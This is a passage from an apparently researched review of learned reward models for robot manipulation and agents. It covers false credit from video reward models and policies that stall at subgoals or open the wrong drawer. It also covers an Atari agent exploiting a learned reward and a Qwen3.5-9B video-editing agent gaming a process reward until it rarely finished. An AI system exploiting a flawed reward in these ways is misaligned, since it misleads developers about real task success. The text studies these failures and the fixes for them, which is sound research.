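The models gave too much reward to unsafe contact, careless work and shortcuts that only looked like completion. In one of the researchers' own videos, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models kept giving high rewards. In another, a robot was pouring nuts onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as some of the nuts spilled beside it.

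Some of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues ranked the attempts. They added up each model's rewards over all frames, which resembles the reward rule that made waiting at the drawer worth 50. Unless the videos all have the same number of frames, an attempt that stays half-finished for a long time can collect a larger total than one that finishes quickly. A model could then disagree with the evaluator even if it scored every frame reasonably.

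Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations, because developers use them for imitation and discard the failures.

To test whether real failures would help, the researchers added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt, without retraining any model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding images from real failed attempts raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest ones. Improvement on those also required an example of how the reward should change during a bad attempt. Nobody had labelled such rewards, so the researchers sampled GVL's own scores ten times and kept a set that ranked two attempts as the human evaluator had. With these examples, agreement rose by about 10% even for pouring and tool use.

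The examples came from the same tasks that GVL then scored. The gain therefore shows that a model can use information about how a particular task goes wrong, but not that a large collection of failures would help it with a new task.

One objection is that large models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet. Tian and colleagues reply that this material rarely shows robots and doesn't include people's judgments of how bad each failure was. Another is that cameras miss forces, sounds and touch. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because people judge the same attempts well without feeling the forces involved. A third is that a model could report its uncertainty instead. They answer that estimating how often a model wrongly approves a failure is very hard without examples of failures.

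RRM-Bench-1K partly supports their case. VLAC-Cut learned from runs with real failures and recoveries, and it detects falls better than any other specialised model with a single camera, but it also gives false credit to half of the failed attempts in the table. More failure data may teach a model to detect setbacks without teaching it what the instruction requires. For the drawer, the most useful examples would be attempts that go smoothly but stop early, and a dataset of accidents could easily omit them.

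### Tracking mistakes and recovery

When a robot drops a bottle and picks it up again, its score should fall and then recover. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains 3,156 attempts at two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles before storing them. The robot makes a mistake in 263 of the attempts, and annotators marked the frames in which each mistake occurs.

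VOC is a poor fit for such videos because it counts a correct fall in the score as an error. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the order of a model's scores with the order of labels that can go down. Each stage of the task has a fixed share of the progress, and the label rises steadily through the stage. During a mistake, the label falls at most as fast as it had been rising, and the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undid. Suppose the label has been rising by 0.002 per frame and stands at 0.5 when the robot drops a bottle. If the label then falls at the same rate, it reaches 0.4 after a 50-frame mistake and 0.3 after a 100-frame mistake.

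*Grana* (2026) labels a similar situation differently. A robot loses a screw, picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole and puts the drill back. The label stays at 6/9 for those 19 seconds because nothing the robot does replaces the screw, and it rises again only when the robot returns to the screw. A label like this could teach a model that a robot can be busy without making progress, which ordinary demonstrations don't teach.

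Wang and colleagues designed their own model, REMORA, to avoid averaging the scores when one frame fits several stages. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels, keeps a memory of earlier frames and chooses, from the likely levels, the one closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test videos contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 0.033. Taking the median of the same probabilities instead gave an error of 0.060. SARM, an earlier model that estimates stages, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA. The parcel test had only one video with a mistake, so it provides little evidence about recovery.

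All 3,156 attempts in this dataset end in success, so a model could do well on it after learning to expect that every mistake is temporary and every task gets finished. That expectation is wrong when a drawer stays open and nothing else happens.

### Choosing videos and training on scores

Despite these faults, some of the models are already useful for sorting finished attempts. Liang and colleagues took 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others and checked how often each model gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 85% of cases and Flora-Rewarder in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice.

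The scores also worked as a filter. When the researchers kept the top tenth of all attempts by final score, 100% of those selected using Robometer were complete, compared with 93% for RoboReward, 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 47% for a random selection. ProcVLM, at 45%, was no better than chance. RoboReward can therefore be good for cleaning a dataset even though it misses nearly every fall.

False credit does more harm when a policy is trained on the scores than when the scores are only used to filter attempts. Flora-Rewarder gave false credit to one video in 34, or 3%. That would hardly matter in a filter, which can discard nine attempts out of ten, but a policy that happened to fail in the same way during training would earn a high reward and learn to repeat the failure. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the models they evaluated is yet good enough to provide step-by-step rewards.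 They cite CriticHack, a study in which training against a fixed reward model could raise both task success and the number of wrong-object failures.

The most important test result depends on how the laboratory uses the score. If the system ends an attempt and gives a reward when the score passes a threshold, the main danger is false credit for an unfinished task. If the laboratory rewards changes in the score, and the score doesn't fall when the robot undoes its work, the robot keeps the credit and may earn it again by repeating the work. If the laboratory gives the full score as a reward at every step, even a model that passed all these tests could leave the arm waiting at the drawer.

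## What policies learn when they are trained against these rewards

The most direct evidence of a subgoal replacing the goal would be a count of how often a robot arm, trained on a reward learned from video, opened the drawer and stayed there. A limited literature search found no such count. The closest robot result is still the test in which Tan and colleagues removed the shaping from Robo-Dopamine, but they didn't count stalled attempts separately.

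A robot arm that stops halfway through a task may have stopped for a reason unrelated to its reward. *CoachSI* (2026) describes two robot policies that succeeded in 79.2% and 86.2% of attempts at single-step tasks but got stuck in longer ones. After a stall, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. When the task instruction was replaced with one that named the next step, the policies completed 4.6 times as many subgoals, while a paraphrase of the original instruction made little difference. The gain was only 10.5 percentage points, so most stalled attempts still didn't move on. The result suggests that an arm might stop at an open drawer because its policy doesn't connect "make tea" with "take the spoon". The experiment changed only the instruction, so it gives no evidence that a reward caused the stalls.

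### The top of the ladder

The clearest case of an agent stopping at a subgoal comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the agent must use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human preferences and demonstrations. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent playing Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there indefinitely.

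The game has both of the features that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high on the ladder because being there usually leads to points. The agent was therefore rewarded for the value of its position, and the subgoal replaced the goal. The case differs from the kitchen tasks because the reward came from people's judgments of game play rather than from progress labels on video clips. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the behaviour but don't report how many runs ended this way.

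Marklund and colleagues classify a second game, Private Eye, differently. The agent has to jump up to a window to catch a suspect. Instead, it moved left and right below the window and sometimes jumped and missed, while the learned reward went up and the game's own score didn't. They infer that the reward model was giving credit for almost catching the suspect, which they distinguish from confusing reward with value. A near miss is a failure that resembles success rather than a step toward it, but the distinction isn't entirely clear here, because the agent has to be under the window before it can jump, so standing there is also a subgoal of sorts.

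### Robometer's recipe on a real arm

Learned rewards don't always lead to such behaviour, and some robots trained on them improve quickly. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report several examples with their own reward model. They train its progress output on t/T, the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, and its success output on a label that is 1 for the last frame of a successful recording and 0 for all earlier frames. The training data include EPIC-KITCHENS, so the open drawer at the end of an "open drawer" clip would count as a finished task. The instruction is the model's only indication that the task was a small one.

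The laboratory then has to turn these outputs into a reward for the arm. Robometer's recipe gives a reward of −1 plus the progress score at every step. When the success probability exceeds 0.6, the attempt ends and the −1 is dropped on that last step. This is close to the "score minus 1" rule in the earlier tables, so the arm loses reward by waiting at an open drawer. But the recipe uses the success output to decide when the task is over, so a false success ends the penalties early.

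In the real-robot test, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues started from π0, a pretrained robot policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a simple task. After at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer, it succeeded in 85%. With RoboReward instead, it succeeded in 55%. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

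A two-stage task is more relevant to subgoals. A general-purpose model split the task into stages, and Robometer's success output triggered the move from the first to the second. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Once the drawer is open, the arm's instruction changes to "take the spoon", so reaching the subgoal doesn't end the attempt. A developer who can list the stages correctly can therefore use a model that recognises only short actions. Each success rate comes from 20 evaluation trials and doesn't separate stalled attempts from other failures.

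### The wrong drawer

A policy can succeed at its task more often while also making one particular mistake more often. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CRITICHACK* with a simulated arm and a three-drawer cabinet. The arm has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and they count a *wrong-object failure* when the task fails and the upper drawer ends up more than 20 mm further open.

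Luo and colleagues used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into a short series of movements by refining them in steps. It had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its success probability for the last frame became the policy's only reward. The arm therefore couldn't collect more reward by staying in one place, which rules out the error of using value as the reward at every step. As a control, they trained the same initial policy with the same method and amount of training, but used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

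| Reward used in training | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-object failures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's full recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The figures come from three to five training runs per reward, tested on 512 starting conditions. The 1.6-point increase under the completion signal is within the margin of error. Robometer's increase was 9.2 points larger, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Only the reward differed, so it caused the extra failures.

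Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a second initial policy. This policy was a less clean starting point because earlier training had already exposed it to both reward models. The rise in wrong-object failures was also smaller, at 3.8 points. Comparing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training showed that training had mostly replaced fumbled attempts with competent ones, some of them on the wrong drawer. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

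The effect persisted on a physical arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2%, and the policies trained on the completion signal 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. A developer who monitored only the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer was working.

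Testing Robometer beforehand might not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures, this drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because in 352 of the 424 failures neither drawer opens far enough to count, and Robometer scores most of those low.

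Robometer can tell different actions apart but not which drawer was opened. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", average scores for the same videos fell below 0.02. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than attempts that opened the top one.

The full recipe has the same weakness. On a separate set of 4,464 drawer attempts, Robometer's success output passed the 0.6 threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed the threshold earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 on average versus step 295 in successes, so the arm was penalized for about 60 fewer steps when it opened the wrong drawer.

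### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a formula for training that penalises change. Suppose training maximises

average score − β · (distance from the initial policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, here the distributions of attempts that the two policies produce. β sets the price of moving away from the initial policy, so a small β means strong optimisation. If all attempts with the same outcome get the same score, the best new policy has these shares:

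new share = old share · exp(score / β) / Z

Z is the sum of old share · exp(score / β) over all outcomes, which makes the new shares add up to 1.

In an invented example, a robot arm has to fetch a spoon from a drawer. Before training, 70% of its attempts achieve nothing and score 0.1, 20% open the drawer and stop there, and 10% deliver the spoon and score 0.9. The table shows what the formula predicts with three scores for opening the drawer.

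| Score for drawer only | β | Nothing | Drawer only | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% | 19% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 3% | 75% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0% | 94% | 6% |

A score of 0.5 is reasonable for an arm that is halfway through the task, but drawer-only attempts still become more common at first. This is because the average score before training is only 0.26, and an outcome becomes more common as long as it scores above the current average. The average reaches 0.5 when β is close to 0.4, and after that drawer-only attempts become less common while successes keep increasing. A developer who stopped training near β = 0.4 would find more attempts ending at the open drawer than before training, even though the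 reward model's scores were reasonable.

If an open drawer scores 0.9, the same as a delivered spoon, training can't favour one over the other. The policy starts with two drawer-only attempts for every success, and no amount of optimisation changes that ratio, so the success rate can never exceed a third. Even so, it has more than tripled by the time β is 0.2. This resembles the drawer experiment, where the average Robometer score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.64 for successes, compared with 0.32 for all attempts.

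With a score of 1.0, the reward is highest for the wrong outcome. The success rate rises at first, because successes and open drawers both replace attempts that achieve nothing, then falls as open drawers replace successes. Luo and colleagues observed this fall in a restricted version of their experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

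The scores in the formula are totals for a whole attempt. If a laboratory gives the progress score as a reward at every step, those rewards add up, and the formula can favour waiting at the drawer, which is consistent with the theory of stalling.

Real training follows the formula only roughly. Luo and colleagues chose β to match the increase in Robometer's average score, and the formula then predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs, including three repetitions. Predictions for some other rewards were much too high. In one case, the formula predicted a 27.7-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 15.5 points. The formula only accounts for changes in how often the policy does things it already did, but training can also produce new behaviour. When the policy was restricted to a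 fixed set of options, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings.

### From the wrong drawer to the unfinished task

In *CRITICHACK*, the arm finishes an action on the wrong object rather than leaving the right task half done, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about subgoals. But the formula doesn't refer to objects. An outcome becomes more common if the initial policy sometimes produces it and it scores above the attempts it can replace. Opening the drawer and then stopping is likely to meet both conditions, because robot policies often fail partway through and a progress score is supposed to give such attempts more credit than those that achieve nothing.

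There are two reasons to expect less trouble from an unfinished task than from opening the wrong drawer. First, a sound progress score rates the delivered spoon clearly higher than the open drawer, so stronger optimisation eventually favours delivering the spoon. Robometer gave the right and wrong drawers almost the same score. Second, unlike opening the wrong drawer, opening the right one is a step towards the goal. An arm that does this more often has more chances to try reaching inside, so a temporary rise in drawer-only attempts may simply mean that it is learning.

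Whether this phase passes depends largely on the gap in reward between success and partial completion. The static tests showed that many reward models don't reliably score a moment higher when it completes a small task than when it is one step in a larger, unfinished task. If a drawer-only attempt scores 0.85 and a success scores 0.9, the gap of 0.05 favours success by a factor of only 1.28 at β = 0.2. A policy that starts with two drawer-only attempts for every success would still produce more drawer-only attempts than successes.

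The main Robometer runs also used its success probability, not its progress score, as the reward. If the task is to fetch a spoon, that probability should be near 0 when the arm has only opened the drawer. The runs with Robometer's full recipe, which includes progress, produced about the same increase in wrong-object failures, but no one has yet repeated the experiment with a task that the arm could leave half done.

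### Predicting the increase before training

The formula needs only the initial policy's attempts, so a developer can use it before training begins. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, where the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube lies nearby. The initial policy tends to pick a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaces stacking the right one. The relevant comparison is therefore between those two outcomes, and an average over all attempts would be misleading.

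Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, and whether this flaw did harm depended on where the cubes stood. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase when a similar, near-red cube was in that position. They rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward model reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. They also correctly predicted no increase for a third arrangement, where the wrong object alternated between a near-red and a blue cube during training.

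Luo and colleagues turned this into a check. The developer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt by outcome, and scores every attempt with the candidate reward. The developer then compares the average score of attempts that ended in the unwanted outcome with the average score of the attempts they compete with. This took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven the researchers had made it before training.

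For the tea task, a laboratory could use "opened the drawer and stopped" as the unwanted outcome. With a progress score, the check would probably raise a flag almost every time, because partial credit is above average by design at the start of training. A more useful check would compare the total reward that drawer-only attempts would earn under the laboratory's reward rule with the total that successes would earn.

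### Taking away the false credit

Luo and colleagues also found a way to lower the scores of attempts that manipulated the wrong object, such as the wrong drawer. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again, and had Robometer score the new frames. If an attempt had opened only the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, the new frames showed the arm beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

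Training on the re-rendered frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, much like training on the completion signal. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had been most harmful, the policies no longer stacked the wrong object, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects didn't help, so the gain came from the reset.

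Two simpler fixes failed. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because nearly every successful attempt nudged another drawer. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this gave failures involving the wrong object higher scores than successes.

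Re-rendering would only partly work for subgoals. The instruction "make a cup of tea" doesn't mention the drawer, so the reset would shut it, and an attempt that stopped after opening the drawer would lose its credit. However, the reset would also put the spoon back, so the arm in a successful attempt would seem to stir with an empty gripper. If the instruction is "open the drawer, take a spoon and stir the tea", the drawer would stay open in the new frames, and opening it would keep all its credit. The method also needs a simulator that can restore the scene, at least during training.

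Another option is to add a second source of information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulated attempts labelled by outcome and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. Starting from the second initial policy, the combined reward raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures, compared with 8.4 points for Robometer alone. But the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the labels were available. A learned score did help in experiments by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who compared Robometer with a reward only for success on two simulated tasks. Policies could eventually master both tasks with either reward, but they needed between a quarter and a half as much experience with Robometer.

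Two other recent methods keep the task reward separate from the learned score. *DenseReward* (2026) adds its learned signal to the simulator's success reward and scales it so that the total over an attempt stays comparable to the reward for finishing. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses the learned progress score as a potential and sets it to zero at the end of an attempt, as the shaping theorem requires.

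*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses stalling directly by scoring the movement instead of the scene. It trains a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next, then compares the prediction with what the robot did. An arm standing at an open drawer gets a low score because nothing is changing, even though the picture still looks like progress. *Dream2Reward* reports less reward hacking and better policies than with other rewards. However, a model trained only on "open the drawer" clips would have no example of what should happen after the drawer is open.

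### A video editor that doesn't finish

Software agents can also get better at the steps of a job and worse at completing it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit film trailers. It chose shots, put them in order, trimmed them, and added sound and transitions, with each of these as a separate type of task. A finished edit received an outcome score. In some training runs, a second AI model also judged every turn the agent took, and this *process reward* entered the training signal with a weight λ:

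signal for a turn = outcome signal + λ · process signal

With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome score fell after about 30 of the 50 training updates. The agent inspected more frames and corrected itself more often, both of which the judge rewarded. It made 166 tool calls per run on average, compared with 52 for an agent trained only on outcomes. It often ran out of budget while still gathering evidence, and the system cut off 44.1% of its runs before they finished, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only agent.

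| Training signal | Overall score | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus process, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% |

This looks a lot like an arm that never leaves the drawer, though the Atari game is a closer match. The process reward was for good working habits, not for being in a particular intermediate state. Zhao and colleagues also compared each turn with the same turn in other attempts at the task, so the average process signal at any turn was zero and an agent couldn't gain just by taking more turns. They suggest that the agent overused habits that had helped it early in training. If so, the means still got in the way of the end, but not because the agent was collecting the value of one state over and over.

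The best overall result came from keeping λ at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, reducing it to zero over the next ten, and training on outcomes alone after that. The agent kept some useful habits and finished far more often. On the longest tasks, which involved sound and transitions, even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training, scoring 0.239 against 0.201, and the declining weight scored 0.293. Process rewards were therefore most useful where a single score at the end gave the agent little information about which of its many steps had helped.

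Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and each score comes from one trained model, so another task might need different timing. The method also needs a reliable outcome score once the process reward is gone. A laboratory could reduce its reward for opening the drawer in the same way if it had another means of telling whether the tea had been made.

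## Subgoals reached in a state the next step cannot use

A robot arm that opens a drawer and moves on can still fail at the next step if it didn't pull the drawer out far enough to reach inside. An arm that picks up a hammer may hold it in a grip that doesn't let it turn the flat face towards the nail. These failures can happen even when the reward model scores the subgoal correctly and the laboratory gives the reward only once. Many different states count as an open drawer, for example, and a reward for the subgoal alone is the same for all of them.

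### The quickest way to open a drawer

Suppose the arm acts ten times a second, the discount factor is 0.99, and the arm receives a reward of 1 at the moment the drawer counts as open. It can open the drawer slightly in 2 seconds or wide in 4.

| | Slightly open | Wide open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 20 | 40 |
| Discounted subgoal reward | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Chance of then grasping the spoon | 20% | 90% |
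| Subgoal reward times that chance | 0.16 | 0.60 |

With a discount of 0.99 per step, the subgoal reward is worth 0.82 for a slight opening that takes 20 steps and 0.67 for a wide one that takes 40. Training on this reward teaches the arm to open the drawer only as far as needed to earn it. When the calculation includes the chance of getting the spoon, the wide opening is worth nearly four times as much as the slight one.

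The two extra seconds reduce the reward by 18%, so they are worthwhile whenever they make the grasp at least 1.22 times as likely. Removing the discount wouldn't solve the problem, because both openings would then earn 1 and the arm would have no reason to prefer either. If the arm can keep trying for the spoon, at two seconds per try, the totals move closer together, to 0.39 and 0.54, but the wide opening still earns more.

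### Best for each step, or best for the whole task

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* splits a task into subtasks, each with its own policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) states the drawer problem precisely for this setting. Dietterich remarks that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because each of their subtasks could end in only one state. In the drawer example, this would mean that the drawer could be open in only one way, so the arm couldn't open it badly.

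In MAXQ, a programmer gives each subtask a condition for ending and a *pseudo-reward* for each state in which it may end. The learner uses the pseudo-reward only while training that subtask. The value of running subtask a as part of a larger task i then has two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward expected while the subtask runs, and C is the reward expected from the rest of the larger task after the subtask ends. In Dietterich's example, a taxi must fetch and deliver a passenger. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. Fetching takes two actions, so V is −2. Delivering takes eight, so C is 20 − 8 = 12. The total value of fetching is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

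A drawer left slightly open lowers C for the larger task, because the spoon is hard to reach. But the policy for opening the drawer trains only on its own rewards and its pseudo-reward, which don't include that C.

Dietterich therefore distinguishes two kinds of optimality. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most total reward of any policy that fits the programmer's division of the task into subtasks. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses. MAXQ's learning algorithm guarantees only recursive optimality.

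He illustrates the gap with a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next. It can leave by an upper or a lower door, and each move gives a reward of -1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors, the robot leaves by the nearer one. If it starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper, it therefore takes 8 moves to reach the goal, when the upper door would have taken 6.

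Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the true values of the two exits, closes the gap. In the kitchen, the equivalent is a pseudo-reward of 0.2 for a slightly open drawer and 0.9 for a wide-open one, which gives the totals in the last row of the table.

But the programmer has to guess these numbers. Dietterich cites a 1995 algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses and revises them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. The algorithm solves the whole problem repeatedly, which can take as long as learning without subtasks. In his experiments, Dietterich gave every successful ending a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well on his test problems, but it treats all successful endings as equal, as the drawer reward does.

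Even a rule this simple can be specified wrongly. If the subtask for the second room also counts leaving that room as a success, the robot will usually head for the nearest door and shuttle between the rooms forever.

Dietterich accepted the weaker guarantee because it lets a programmer reuse subtasks. A policy that opens drawers regardless of what comes next can be used both for airing a drawer and for fetching a spoon. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points to a compromise within MAXQ, in which the programmer gives the subtask relevant facts about the larger task as input. The drawer policy could then open the drawer further when the arm needs to reach inside.

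### Letting the next skill judge the result

Researchers can also use the next skill to learn how good an end state is, where a skill is a trained policy for one subtask. Running skills in sequence often fails because a skill starts from a state that was not in its training. In 2018, Clegg and colleagues proposed training each skill further on the states in which the previous one ends. But a skill that starts from more varied states also tends to end in more varied states, so the range of starting states to handle grows with each skill in the sequence.

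Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, add pressure from the other side. They train a network D to separate good starting states for the next skill from the states in which the current skill ends:

loss = average of (D(s) − 1)² over good starting states + average of D(s)² over end states

A starting state counts as good if the next skill succeeded from it. The current skill then trains on a weighted sum of its task reward, a reward for resembling demonstrations, and the value of D at the state where it finishes. The arm receives the D term only when it completes the subtask, so it can't collect more of it by staying in a promising position.

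The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that assembles IKEA furniture in four steps, and compared it with the 2018 method. They measured progress as the average share of the four steps completed.

| | Progress, 2018 method | Progress, with D | Success, 2018 method | Success, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.63 | 0.90 | 59% | 87% |
| Chair | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0% | 56% |

Without D, the arm completed about three of the chair's four steps on average and never finished a chair. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the third step, which left the parts in too wide a range of positions for the fourth to handle. With D, that range stopped growing. A developer who looked only at average progress would have thought the older method better at chairs than at tables.

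The method needs a task that is already divided into subtasks and a signal when each one succeeds. The researchers also used 200 scripted demonstrations for each part and gave the policies the exact positions of all the pieces. After each step, the arm returned to a fixed pose, which made the hand-over easier. D measures how closely a state resembles starting states that have worked before, so an equally good but unfamiliar position may earn less reward.

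In *Sequential Dexterity*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead predict how well the next skill will do. Their robot hand finds a toy block in a pile, turns it, grasps it and inserts it into a structure. The reward for grasping depends only on whether the hand has lifted the block, although some grips make insertion impossible. The researchers first train the skills in order, starting each from states where the previous skill ended successfully. They then fit a function F, which takes the last ten steps of one skill and predicts the total reward the next skill will earn. F needs ten steps because a single moment doesn't show whether the block is still moving.

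The previous skill then trains again with a new reward:

new reward = λ₁ · own reward + λ₂ · F(last ten steps)

This process starts with the second-to-last skill and works backwards. Insertion changes how the hand grasps the block, which in turn changes how the hand leaves the block after turning it. Lee and colleagues' D links only neighbouring skills, whereas here the requirements of the last step can affect the first.

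F is an estimate of value, so this method deliberately includes value in the reward. F applies at the end of a skill, unlike a reward given at every step beside an open drawer, and serves the same purpose there as Dietterich's pseudo-reward of 0.2 or 0.9.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also use F to choose which skill to run. Their system checks the skills from last to first and runs the first it finds whose predicted reward exceeds a threshold. If none does, the hand starts again from the beginning. The hand can therefore skip a step that is already complete or return to an earlier one after dropping the block. If F overestimates the reward, the hand switches too early, for instance before the block is stable.

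They report that training in both directions made the whole chain succeed more often, and that the skills worked on a real hand without further training. But F can only be as good as the skill and reward used to train it. If the insertion reward gives false credit for a block that rests on top of the structure, F will favour grips that lead there. If the next skill improves later, F will still reflect what the old version could do.

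### Scoring a step by its place in the task

Video reward models for long tasks estimate which step the robot is on and score that step as part of the whole task. This counters the problem of reward peaking at a subgoal, since an open drawer counts as only one step of four. But this scoring doesn't automatically distinguish a slightly open drawer from a wide-open one.

REDS, by Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, grew out of a furniture task in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it and tightens it. The researchers found that earlier learned rewards gave too much weight to picking up the leg. In their method, people or a program mark the current subtask in every frame, and the subtask's number serves as the true reward. Training minimises the distance

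√((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the learned reward and the subtask number. The distance is 0 when the two rise and fall together exactly. A second term makes the score rise within each subtask of an expert demonstration. When the robot acts on its own, REDS infers the subtask by finding the description that best matches the recent video.

The method bounds how much a policy can lose by training on the learned reward, but that loss is relative to the subtask number. The number rises by one whether the drawer is slightly or fully open, as long as the annotator accepts both.

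Kim and colleagues address part of the problem when they retrain the model on the robot's own attempts. If the video matches its subtask less well than the demonstrations did, they mark that subtask as failed and assign the rest of the attempt to it. If the match score drops when an arm fails to open the drawer properly, the arm would get no credit for later steps, even if it then moves as if taking a spoon.

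Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, criticise REDS for producing a score that rises in steps and for confusing subtasks with similar descriptions. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" would be an obvious pair. SARM has one network for the stage and another for progress within it. Its labels also avoid the fault of plain elapsed time, which could give the same flattened T-shirt any label from 0.2 to 0.8. The label for a frame in stage k is

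y = P + α · τ

Here α is stage k's average share of a recording, P is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages, and τ runs from 0 to 1 within the stage. If the tea recording from earlier is typical, opening the drawer and taking the spoon each have a share of 0.20. A frame halfway through taking the spoon gets 0.30, however slowly the person moves.

If people in the demonstrations always open the drawer wide, SARM could give a slightly open drawer less credit, because it would look like the middle of the first stage. None of the demonstrations shows a hammer held in the wrong grip, so the score for that state depends on how the network generalises.

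The score changes abruptly when the network misclassifies a stage. If the spoon is still in the drawer but the network classifies the arm as about to close it, the score jumps from 0.20 to 0.40 though nothing has happened. The fixed order of stages is also a problem, because Chen, Yu and colleagues discard any recording that lacks the full sequence, even if the person made tea sooner by leaving the drawer open.

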